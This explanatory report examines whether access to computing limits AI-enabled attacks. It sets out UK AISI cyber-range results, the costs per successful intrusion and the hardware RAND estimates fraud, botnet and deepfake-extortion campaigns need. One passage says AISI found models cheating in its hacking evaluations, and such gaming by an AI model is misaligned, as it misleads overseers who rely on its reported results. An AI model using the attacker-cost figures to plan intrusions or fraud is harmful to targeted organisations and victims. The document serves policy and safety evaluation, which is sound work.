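# Access to computing as a limit on large-scale attacks that use AI

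## What computing an attack needs and how it is obtained

Access to computing is one limit on attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as a break-in at a company, a fraud aimed at thousands of people, or a flood of propaganda. The attacker has to run a model on some computer, and a large operation may also need a network through which many copies of the model share their work. Governments can restrict chip sales, companies that rent out computers can check who rents them, and companies that sell AI can close accounts. How much these measures reduce the harm depends on how much computing the attack needs and where else the attacker could get it.

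Some researchers and policymakers think that access to computing limits how much harm an attack using AI can do, and that states can control this access because chips are physical goods that few firms make or own. Others think the most dangerous attacks need too little computing for states to catch them this way.

"Compute" means the processing capacity used to train or run AI models. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations, money, or tokens, which are the units of text a language model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations these models need. Because chips differ in speed, *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, converts them into equivalents of one product, Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's peak rate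 of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is running.

### Training, inference and ordinary servers

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters over an enormous body of data, which takes a great many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, at the same time. A single run would therefore take roughly tens of thousands of chips. An attacker who uses an existing model does not need this training compute. Some developers publish the parameters of their finished models, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The compute needed for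 training therefore limits who can create a powerful model, but not who can run one whose parameters are already public. An attacker who gives an existing model further training in a special skill falls between these two cases.

Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and the attacker does have to pay for it or get someone else to pay. Inference has two stages. The model first processes the whole input at once, at a speed limited by the chip's arithmetic. It then writes its output one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory, so memory speed limits this stage. A long input slows both stages. This matters for agents, which are models set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, because an agent's input includes a growing record of its commands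 and their results.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much less output the same hardware produces as agents' records grow and make their inputs longer. The estimate assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, as of the end of 2025, run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they would produce about 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the rate falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million, a fortieth of the first figure.

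An attack also needs servers that send messages or receive stolen data, a separate machine for each agent, and a channel through which the agents coordinate. None of this infrastructure needs AI chips. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, an undated set of forecasts about AI and cybercrime, rates setting up infrastructure as no bottleneck in either of the two kinds of attack it covers. Coordination can take little computing. In an experiment reported in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents shared findings on a simple message board, which ran as one small service for all the runs and shut down when idle. With 250 agents working at once, 0.19 percent of transmissions failed.

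But a channel that uses little computing does not make a large team effective. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64. The exact size at which performance starts to fall is uncertain, because they ran each large size only one to five times and the biggest teams saw an abridged index of the board. They attribute the decline to members copying one another and settling on one approach too soon.

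Attackers can usually get infrastructure easily, but denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, are a partial exception. The attacker needs many hijacked machines to send the traffic, and Golden Gate Institute expects AI to add little to the crudest form of the attack because machines that are easy to hijack may run out. A shortage of these machines would limit the attacker's computing, but controls on AI chips would not affect the supply because the machines are home routers and office computers.

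### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits an attack, so that more of any other input adds little. At least five things other than compute can be the binding constraint. The model may not be capable enough for the task, however much the attacker spends. The attacker may lack access to targets, because few exist or because they are well defended. Some steps may require human skill that the model cannot replace, such as laundering the proceeds, and others may require physical means, such as a laboratory or a person on the spot. The attacker may also have too little time, for example if defenders discover an intrusion after six hours.

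Security specialists divide an attack into a chain of stages. The best-known version, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has seven, from reconnaissance through exploitation to "actions on objectives". In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used such chains to look for bottlenecks, meaning stages where attackers face significant hurdles of time, effort, knowledge or scale. They drew on records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the resources each stage had required.

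Golden Gate Institute argues that if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some type per week, something must be keeping them from carrying out 2,000. It may be a rate-limiting step, which gets steeply harder as attackers do more of it, such as finding another vulnerable company. Or it may be a reaction to the attacks themselves, such as retaliation, prosecution or warier victims. By this reasoning, an advance in AI will raise the rate of attacks significantly if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, if no such reaction is limiting attacks, and if it does not help defenders as much.

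The Institute offers these as sufficient conditions. Policy arguments usually need the converse, that an advance raises the rate *only* if it relieves every rate-limiting step, and this holds exactly only when the chain is rigid. Let step *i* have a capacity of *c*ᵢ attacks per week. In a rigid chain the rate of completed attacks is the smallest of these:

A = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fraud ring can find 10,000 victims a week, hold convincing conversations with 500, and launder the payments of 20. A model that lets it hold a hundred times as many conversations still leaves it at 20 frauds a week. If the ring could also hold only 20 conversations, increasing its capacity for either conversation or laundering alone would not raise the total. Real operations are more flexible. A ring that no longer pays people to write messages can spend that money on launderers,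 which somewhat increases the number of frauds even though the AI does no laundering.

Likewise, halving an attacker's compute lowers the rate of attacks only if the steps that need compute are already the bottleneck or become it. In the Golden Gate Institute's breakdown of targeted phishing, where the attacker writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim, the bottlenecks are finding targets, persuading them, and then moving through the victim's network and locating what is worth stealing. The factors limiting these steps include a finite pool of victims and the risk that a clumsy model generates enough extra traffic to reveal the intrusion, but not compute. These are the Institute's judgments, not measurements. Its ratings of what AI can automate start from GPT-4-class models, so they are a poor guide to present systems, though its list of steps has aged better.

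### Whether an attack is possible, and how many can run

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets people launch attacks that were previously beyond their skill, from throughput uplift, where it lets them launch more or faster attacks. They found that AI mainly added speed and scale, but this finding was based on tests of an early-2025 model that solved 11 of 50 security challenges, so it is weak evidence about later models. The distinction still matters because compute affects the two kinds of uplift very differently.

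Throughput is the simple case. Twice the hardware runs twice as many agents, and if each agent has its own target, the attacker covers twice as many targets. Against a single hard target the return is much smaller. Wang and colleagues treat the scores of independent attempts as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then

μ + σ·a(N), where a(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) for large N.

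The exact value of a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and 2.75 for two hundred. Going from ten agents to a hundred therefore adds about one standard deviation, and going from a hundred to two hundred adds about a quarter of one.

One of the twelve tasks was to exploit a flaw in a web browser, scored from 0 to 16 by milestones reached. A single agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, averaged 3.75. The best of a hundred such agents reached 6.0, and the best of ten teams of ten cooperating agents reached 7.0. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both the independent agents and the teams reached 16. The small model's capability was therefore the limit, and running a hundred times as many agents did not overcome it.

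The experiment covered only one flaw, which was patched in 2024, and a program scored every run so that the experimenters could pick out the best. A real attacker may have no such program, and a hundred attempts would then be worth less than the formula implies. With some real targets, though, attackers can easily tell whether an attempt succeeded because they can see whether they got in.

### How many agents the hardware can run

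The number of agents that can work at the same time follows from a division:

N = R / r

The hardware can run R/r agents at once, where R is the number of tokens per second it produces and r is the number each agent uses. As an illustration with round numbers, hardware that produces 1,000,000 tokens per second can run 20,000 agents that each use 50. Removing half the chips would reduce this to 10,000 agents.

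Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens per second on short inputs. It treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed a human user finds acceptable. At that speed, a rack could serve about 11,400 users at once, or run the same number of agents with short memories, which is about 160 per chip. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI's worldwide total implies roughly 10,000 tokens per second per rack, enough for about 300 agents at the same speed, or four per chip.

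The lower figure is closer to practice. Wang and colleagues ran about ten agents on every four of Nvidia's H200 chips, so 100 agents used 40 chips for twelve hours. The agreement is rough, because their model was much smaller than Kimi K2.6, their chips were older, and they left enough spare capacity that no agent had to wait. Still, it suggests that dividing a chip's advertised output by a chat user's reading speed overstates the number of agents an attacker could run by a factor of ten or more.

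Two adjustments to r favour the attacker. Agents spend part of their time waiting for a program to finish or a website to respond, and r should be an average that includes those pauses. An attacker in no hurry can also accept a lower r and run more agents. But a low r is a disadvantage when time is short. If an intrusion takes one agent 10 million output tokens (again an illustrative figure), it will last 200,000 seconds at 50 tokens per second, or more than two days. If the defenders notice within one day, extra chips help only to the extent that the work can be divided among several agents or the chips can make a single agent faster.

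The token budget *b*, the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt, is a more useful quantity for repeated attempts. Hardware that produces R tokens per second can run Rt/b full-length attempts in t seconds. For example, if it produces 100,000 tokens per second and each attempt uses 10 million tokens, it can run 864 attempts a day.

The weakest part of any such estimate is how much work a token represents. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes this kind of calculation for OpenAI's hardware in 2025, which it estimates could process about 19 trillion tokens a day. If human thought is assumed to run at 240,000 tokens per working day, that capacity equals 80 million workers. If the calculation instead uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, the result is between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate is 7 million, with a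 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only tasks the models can do. Any estimate of the size of an attacker's fleet should have a similarly wide range unless someone has measured r for that attack.

### Five routes and three points of control

An attacker can buy chips and run an open-weight model on them, or rent machines from a cloud provider, which offers what the Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* describes as metered, on-demand access to computing resources. He can also pay a model provider, which runs a model on its own or rented machines and sells access to the output. He can steal computing by taking over someone else's machines, cloud account or model account. An attack can also come from within a developer's own cluster, if an employee or intruder misuses the cluster or if an agent the developer is running there acts against outside systems.

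Sellers can refuse to sell a customer chips, rent them machines, or let them open or keep an account to use a model.

| Route | What the attacker gets | Where a seller can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Chips, with any open-weight model | Chip sale |
| Rented cloud | Machines for a time, with any open-weight model | Cloud rental |
| Paid model access | Output of the provider's model | Model account |
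| Theft | Somebody else's machines or account | Nowhere in advance; the owner or provider can cut off access on discovery |
| Developer's own cluster | The developer's machines and models | Nowhere; only the developer's internal controls apply |

Checks on customers do not stop a thief who uses a real customer's access, because the provider has already verified that customer. If the thief uses a developer's own cluster, there is no sale to refuse. Chip sales happen earlier, since every cloud provider had to get its chips from somebody, but a provider that bought its chips lawfully can rent them to a person who could not have bought them.

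The route also determines which model the attacker can use. The strongest models are mostly closed, so someone with only his own or rented chips has to use open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI ranked Kimi K2.6 as the most capable open model on its index, at about the level GPT-5 had reached in August 2025. Extra compute can make up part of such a gap. Wang and colleagues compared teams of the small Qwen model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at equal cost, and the teams did better on four of eight tasks, though few if any of the tasks involved security. Refusing someone a model account may therefore leave him with a worse model, a larger bill for chips, or both. How much this hinders him depends on the task.

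### Who holds the compute

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. (Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centres.) The market for renting computers of all kinds is also concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures that put Amazon's share at 26 percent, Microsoft's at 19 percent and Google's at 16 percent. AI-specific services make up around a third of that market.

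OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and the big cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside open-weight ones, as Epoch AI notes. A firm like Amazon or Microsoft can therefore act at two of the three points of control, the rental and the model account. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

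The remaining 29 percent comes to nearly 6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Smaller clouds, Chinese companies and many others hold this computing power, and Epoch AI's count of Chinese compute omits smuggled chips. Anyone assembling a million chips has to deal with a few firms that governments know by name, but the team of 100 agents described above needed 40 chips, which many companies could supply.

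Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, but its rough indicators of demand have been growing tenfold a year. If that continues, running large models will become more expensive for everyone, including attackers, which would presumably make stolen access more attractive.

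## Simulated network attacks: success against computing spent

The best evidence on how much extra compute helps an attacker comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gives an agent a hacking task and a token budget, then records how far the agent has got at each level of token use. Narrow tasks require the agent to find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. Other tasks take place on a cyber range, a simulated network with built-in weaknesses, where the agent has to carry an attack from first access to control of the whole network.

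These budgets include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so they are not directly comparable with the output rates given earlier.

### The 32-step corporate network

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where the full attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them, up from its first estimate of 14. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

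Performance rose with the logarithm of the tokens spent, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59 percent. The operator needed only a larger budget, not special skill, to get these gains. The 59 percent seems to be relative to the steps completed at 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about 60 percent more than the 9.8 it averaged with 10 million.

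None of the seven models completed the attack. The best run reached 22 steps, which AISI equated with about 6 of the expert's 14 hours, so the last ten steps held more than half the work. There were also fewer runs at the larger budgets. AISI reported in April that four of the models had 10 or 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only five each up to 100 million, and that two older models had none above 10 million.

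Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The best of the original seven models had averaged 1.4 of that range's seven steps.

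By August, four closed models had completed "The Last Ones", according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The best of them succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released three months after Mythos Preview, succeeded in 1 of 10.

Better models have helped more than additional tokens. At 10 million tokens, the average rose nearly sixfold over eighteen months as new models came out, from 1.7 steps to 9.8, while using ten times as many tokens raised it by at most 59 percent. Mythos Preview completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May, though with so few attempts the difference could be chance.

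Model capability and token budget also interact, because a weak model can do little with extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from AISI, examined whether five models were still improving on the range at 100 million tokens. It counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because it could not manage the next steps however many tokens it used. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high average with few steps left to gain. The April version had still been improving at that budget.

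### Why success follows the logarithm of tokens

The narrow tasks show the same pattern with a much larger sample. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reported tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed their records to keep them working. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than newer ones. In the later, larger set of results that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

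AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If success rises with the logarithm between those two points, then

S = 5 + 5.4 · log₂(T / 2),

where S is the success rate in percent and T is the budget in millions of tokens. Going from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points for an extra 2 million tokens per attempt. Going from 25 million to 50 million adds the same 5.4 points, but costs an extra 25 million. An attacker who pays for more compute therefore always gets something for it, at a price that doubles each time.

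The curve describes a collection of tasks, and any single task can behave quite differently. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, suggests that the curve rises smoothly because the tasks vary in difficulty, and each larger budget lets models complete another group of them. A single task may have a minimum budget below which every attempt fails. No model that AISI had tested by July 2026 completed "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

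### Longer tasks need more tokens

In the July report AISI asked how the tokens a task needs depend on its length, which it measured by the time a skilled human would take. It used 78 of its own narrow security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For each task it took the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded. The result was roughly a power law:

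T = k · hᵅ, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

Here T is the number of tokens, h is the human time, and k is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens if α is 1, and 1.6 times as many if α is 0.7. For α between 0.7 and 1, a task ten times as long takes between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a good deal around this trend.

AISI also gives rough amounts: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These amounts grow faster than the exponent α implies. If α is at most 1, a 40-hour working week should take at most 40 times as many tokens as one hour, so if an hour's task needs 3 million tokens, a week's task should need at most 120 million. The rough amounts may describe ordinary runs, which use more tokens than the most efficient successful run, but AISI has not yet published the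 full analysis. In an Epoch AI test that AISI cites, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. An attack that would take an expert a week could plausibly need from about a hundred million to several billion tokens.

A related measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. AISI estimates that, for the best models on its narrow tasks, the 80 percent horizon rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. Tasks seven times as long therefore need twenty times the tokens, whereas the power law would have predicted only four to seven times. The difference probably arises because the horizon requires success 80 percent of the time, while the power law is based on the fewest tokens used in any observed success.

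The 14-hour estimate is weakly supported. When AISI described its suite in May, the longest task took 12 hours, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and most of the completion times were expert estimates, not measurements. AISI also said that it could not calculate horizons for the latest models without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, because they succeeded at nearly every task. The later estimate of 14 hours therefore seems to be longer than any of the tasks that support it. In a second AISI result, which stays within the suite's range of task lengths, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same increase in budget.

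Larger budgets also make progress between models look faster. For models released in the year before July 2026, the fitted trend in the horizon was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Attackers with newer models gain more from the same amount of extra compute, so they would also lose more under a compute limit.

### The cost of one success

An attacker who can try repeatedly cares less about the success rate of a single attempt than about what a success costs on average. Irregular proposed measuring this as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is

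C = c / p.

In AISI's March tests, an attempt at a narrow task, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 an attempt, a success costs $20 on average if half the attempts succeed, $100 if one in ten does, and $1,000 if one in a hundred does. At $60 an attempt, the last figure would be $6,000. Irregular, which limited its agents' turns rather than their tokens, paid under $1 per attempt at easy challenges, up to $20 at most hard ones, and nearly $100 at a few.

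The budget affects both parts of the fraction. With too few tokens almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is very high. With too many, the attacker pays for agents that made a fatal mistake long ago and are still working. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell and then rose as budgets increased. The formula for S above gives the same shape:

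| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Success rate | Attempts per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 20 | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 9.6 | 38 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 6.3 | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 4.7 | 75 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 3.3 | 167 million |

The table counts every attempt as using its whole budget. In practice a successful agent stops early, so the later rows somewhat overstate the computing used. In this example, attempts of about 4 million tokens use the least computing per success, but those successes are at the easier tasks in the suite. If a task needs 30 million tokens, no number of 4-million-token attempts will solve it.

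An attempt at the range costs more than one at a narrow task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 did not complete the range. If a model with Mythos Preview's April success rate of 3 in 10 cost $85 per run, a completed attack would cost $283, or about $14 for each of the expert's 20 hours. A more capable model may well cost more, but even at ten times the price per run, a completed attack would cost less than $3,000. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price is misleading because it got less far on the range than Sonnet 4.5, and a model that never completes the attack has no finite cost per success.

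In other tests, costs for short tasks were of the same order or lower. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026) ran agents on 39 public hacking challenges with a spending limit on each attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94 percent of them, and most of the models that solved a substantial share cost about $1 to $4 per challenge solved. Those figures include three runs at every challenge, so the cost per successful run is about a third of that.

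The results for DeepSeek v4 Flash show diminishing returns on spending. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76 to 86 percent. The average cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but each additional solved challenge cost about $4.60. These amounts are a poor guide to the cost of attacks on real networks, because the challenges are short exercises with public descriptions and some models' training data may have included the solutions.

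New models lower the cost of a successful attack, as do cheaper tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ten long, multi-stage scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 percent with Sol to 59 percent with Astra. At the same cost per attempt, that increase would cut the cost per success by more than half. In separate tests on real software and devices, Irregular found that successful runs also became substantially cheaper, assuming both models had the same price per token.

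### Hard targets and many targets

These results may show that compute is an important limit, since agents solve harder tasks when they have more of it and every completion of the range used many tokens. But a whole attempt costs less than a hundred dollars, which could also mean that compute hardly limits anyone. The answer depends on whether the attacker wants to get into one difficult network or a great many easier ones.

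On a single network, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 to 16 of the 32 steps, a little under two steps per doubling. A control that halved an attacker's budget would therefore lower that average by about two steps. The attacker would also struggle to make up for the model's weakness by spending more. If the logarithmic trend continued, which nobody has tested, an average of 32 steps would take nearly 40 billion tokens and over $30,000 per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack with at most 100 million tokens. An attacker using Opus 4.6 on one network would therefore gain far more from a better model than from additional chips.

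No model had finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, but that many tokens cost only about $25 at the price of Opus 4.6. No control on chips or cloud rental could keep someone from buying that much computing, and someone with a stolen account could buy many times more.

For an attacker with many targets, the cost rises with the number of networks. At the same price, one attempt at each of 1,000 networks costs $85,000, and 10,000 networks cost $850,000. But the agent in AISI's range starts with access to the network, so a real attacker would first need a way into each one. Someone with access to 50 networks could try them all for $4,250, and would then be limited by access rather than compute.

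Long tasks are the other case in which compute may limit an attacker. At 85 cents per million tokens, an attempt that uses 1 billion tokens costs $850 and one that uses 10 billion costs $8,500. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs on average $8,500 in the first case and $85,000 in the second. A government or a successful criminal group could easily pay this, but a lone attacker probably could not do so often. These figures depend on the uncertain token counts given above for week-long work, and prices per token have been falling.

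Spreading a long task over many machines may not help either. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each used a tenth as many tokens, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. On tasks where the agent works with tools over many steps, the ten attempts did only slightly better. The success rate rose from 66 to 72 percent on software tasks done from a command line, and from 67 to 70 percent on a second software test. The advantage appeared only near the largest token budgets, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

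None of these comparisons used security tasks, but there too, a second attempt is probably not worth making until each attempt is long enough to get past the early steps. If so, an attacker with one hard target would do best to run a single agent for a long time. That agent would need few chips at any moment, so the attacker would look to a cloud provider like any other small customer.

### Networks without defenders

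All of these figures come from networks that nobody was defending. AISI states that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and that agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but it cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. UK AISI / CAISI add that the range contains a route of attack that its designers deliberately included. A real network may have no complete route, in which case extra tokens would not help the attack succeed.

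Alarms would probably limit an attacker more by raising the number of targets he needs than by raising the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, and that discovery ends the attack. Only 19 percent of attempts would escape notice (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), so a model that completes 6 in 10 attempts on an undefended network would complete about 12 in 100 on this one. At $85 per attempt, the cost of a success would rise from $142 to around $730, which is still cheap. But the attacker would go through eight or nine networks for each success instead of fewer than two, and every discovery would warn somebody. He would run out of networks he can access long before he ran out of money.

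Extra tokens may also help less against defenders than they do on the range. AISI finds that they help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running a program, and recover from mistakes. They may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. On a set of medical questions where the agent had no such check, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. An attacker's agent usually cannot see whether a defender has noticed it, so more tokens may not make it stealthier.

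AISI's agents also received feedback from the test when they had succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure the effect of this feedback on the security tasks. In their other tests, it made a considerable difference on some kinds of question but had no clear effect on others, including the command-line tasks, which are perhaps the closest to hacking.

The only available measurement of stealth supports the same conclusion. In tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but scored about the same in evading detection (52 percent against 51). Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and the successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular did not vary the computing budget in these comparisons, so the results don't rule out that a much larger budget would have helped.

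Two other features of the tests inflate the success rates as estimates of what an attacker could achieve. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the safeguards that the closed American models have when the public uses them. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so some recorded successes may have come from shortcuts that exist only in a test.

Other features of the tests make the success rates too low. AISI used a simple set-up with little tuning, and several models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. A skilled group that built better tools around the same model might need fewer tokens, which would make compute even less of a limit on attacks.

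## Fraud and influence campaigns: the hardware they need

An agent needs many millions of tokens to break into a network, but other attacks use simpler output, such as a deceptive e-mail, a fake photograph or a post from an invented person. The fullest case that such attacks need too little computing for controls to stop them is *Small models, big threats* (2026), a preprint by Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research institute. Puri estimates that nearly all the campaigns he examined could run on consumer hardware, using open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

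Puri added measurements to an argument others had already made. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) had criticised policies that assume dangerous models will be large and closed, and will run on clusters big enough to track.

### How Puri estimated the hardware

Puri started from four kinds of attack that have already happened. In 2015, fraudsters posing as employees of Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, persuaded its staff to transfer more than $46 million. Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 divisive tweets in two weeks. An app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which extortionists used to threaten their victims. Fraudsters also cloned the voices of people their victims knew and called to ask for money.

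He split each campaign into the pieces of text, image and audio that a model would have to produce. He then measured the work each piece takes on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Adding up the pieces and dividing by the time available gives the speed the hardware must sustain:

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / T

Here pⱼ is the work needed for item j and T is the time the attacker has. Puri calculated C separately for arithmetic and for memory traffic, because either can be the limit.

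Many inputs are uncertain, including message length and model size. Puri therefore ran the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, and kept the middle 95 percent of the results. He then multiplied the upper bounds by ten to cover work he had left out, such as researching victims or reasoning at length before writing. He divided the lower bounds by ten because attackers may run models more efficiently than he did.

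The last column of this table follows from his ranges, before those adjustments.

| Campaign | What the model produces | Time | Fastest average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail fraud against one company | 2,500–25,000 messages of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days | 10 tokens per second |
| Political botnet | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days | 8 tokens per second |
| Extortion with fake nudes | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days | One image every 29 seconds |
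| Voice-cloning fraud | One spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds | 30 tokens per second |

Puri estimates that ten V100s would exceed the upper bound for every campaign, and that a buyer could get them second-hand for thousands of dollars. A single V100, or the M2 Ultra chip in some Apple desktop computers, could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. US export controls did not cover either chip.

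The whole botnet writes at less than a quarter of the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI allows for a single chat user. Its 100,000 posts come to at most 10 million tokens. Puri's figures imply a price of about $8 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so the posts would cost at most about $80. Adding a 150-token prompt for each post, as in Puri's measurements, brings the total to at most 25 million tokens. No model has completed AISI's 32-step network attack with so few tokens.

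Puri compared the chips' speed but not their memory capacity. At the precision he used, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, and the largest V100 holds 32. An attacker with one chip would therefore have to compress the model or choose a smaller one, but ten chips together could hold it.

### Whether small models are good enough

The estimate is useful only if a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the job. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven this, and the evidence he cites is stronger for some campaigns than for others.

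Puri's evidence is best for fake images, because DeepNude was itself a small model and people used it for extortion. He also cites experiments in which people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices from small models only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Images from newer models are even harder to detect. According to a December 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, although some of those models may be much larger than the ones Puri studied.

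For political posts, he cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as many larger ones. This supports his assumption for single messages, but it is weaker evidence for scams in which the fraudster has to keep up a conversation for weeks and answer a suspicious victim's questions.

The evidence that small open models are good enough for e-mail fraud is indirect. In the experiment Puri cites, deceptive e-mails written by Claude 3.5, a closed model, were as persuasive as those written by human experts. He infers that small open models could do as well because several of them have overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. But users there judge ordinary answers, so a high ranking does not establish that a model can write persuasive deceptive e-mails.

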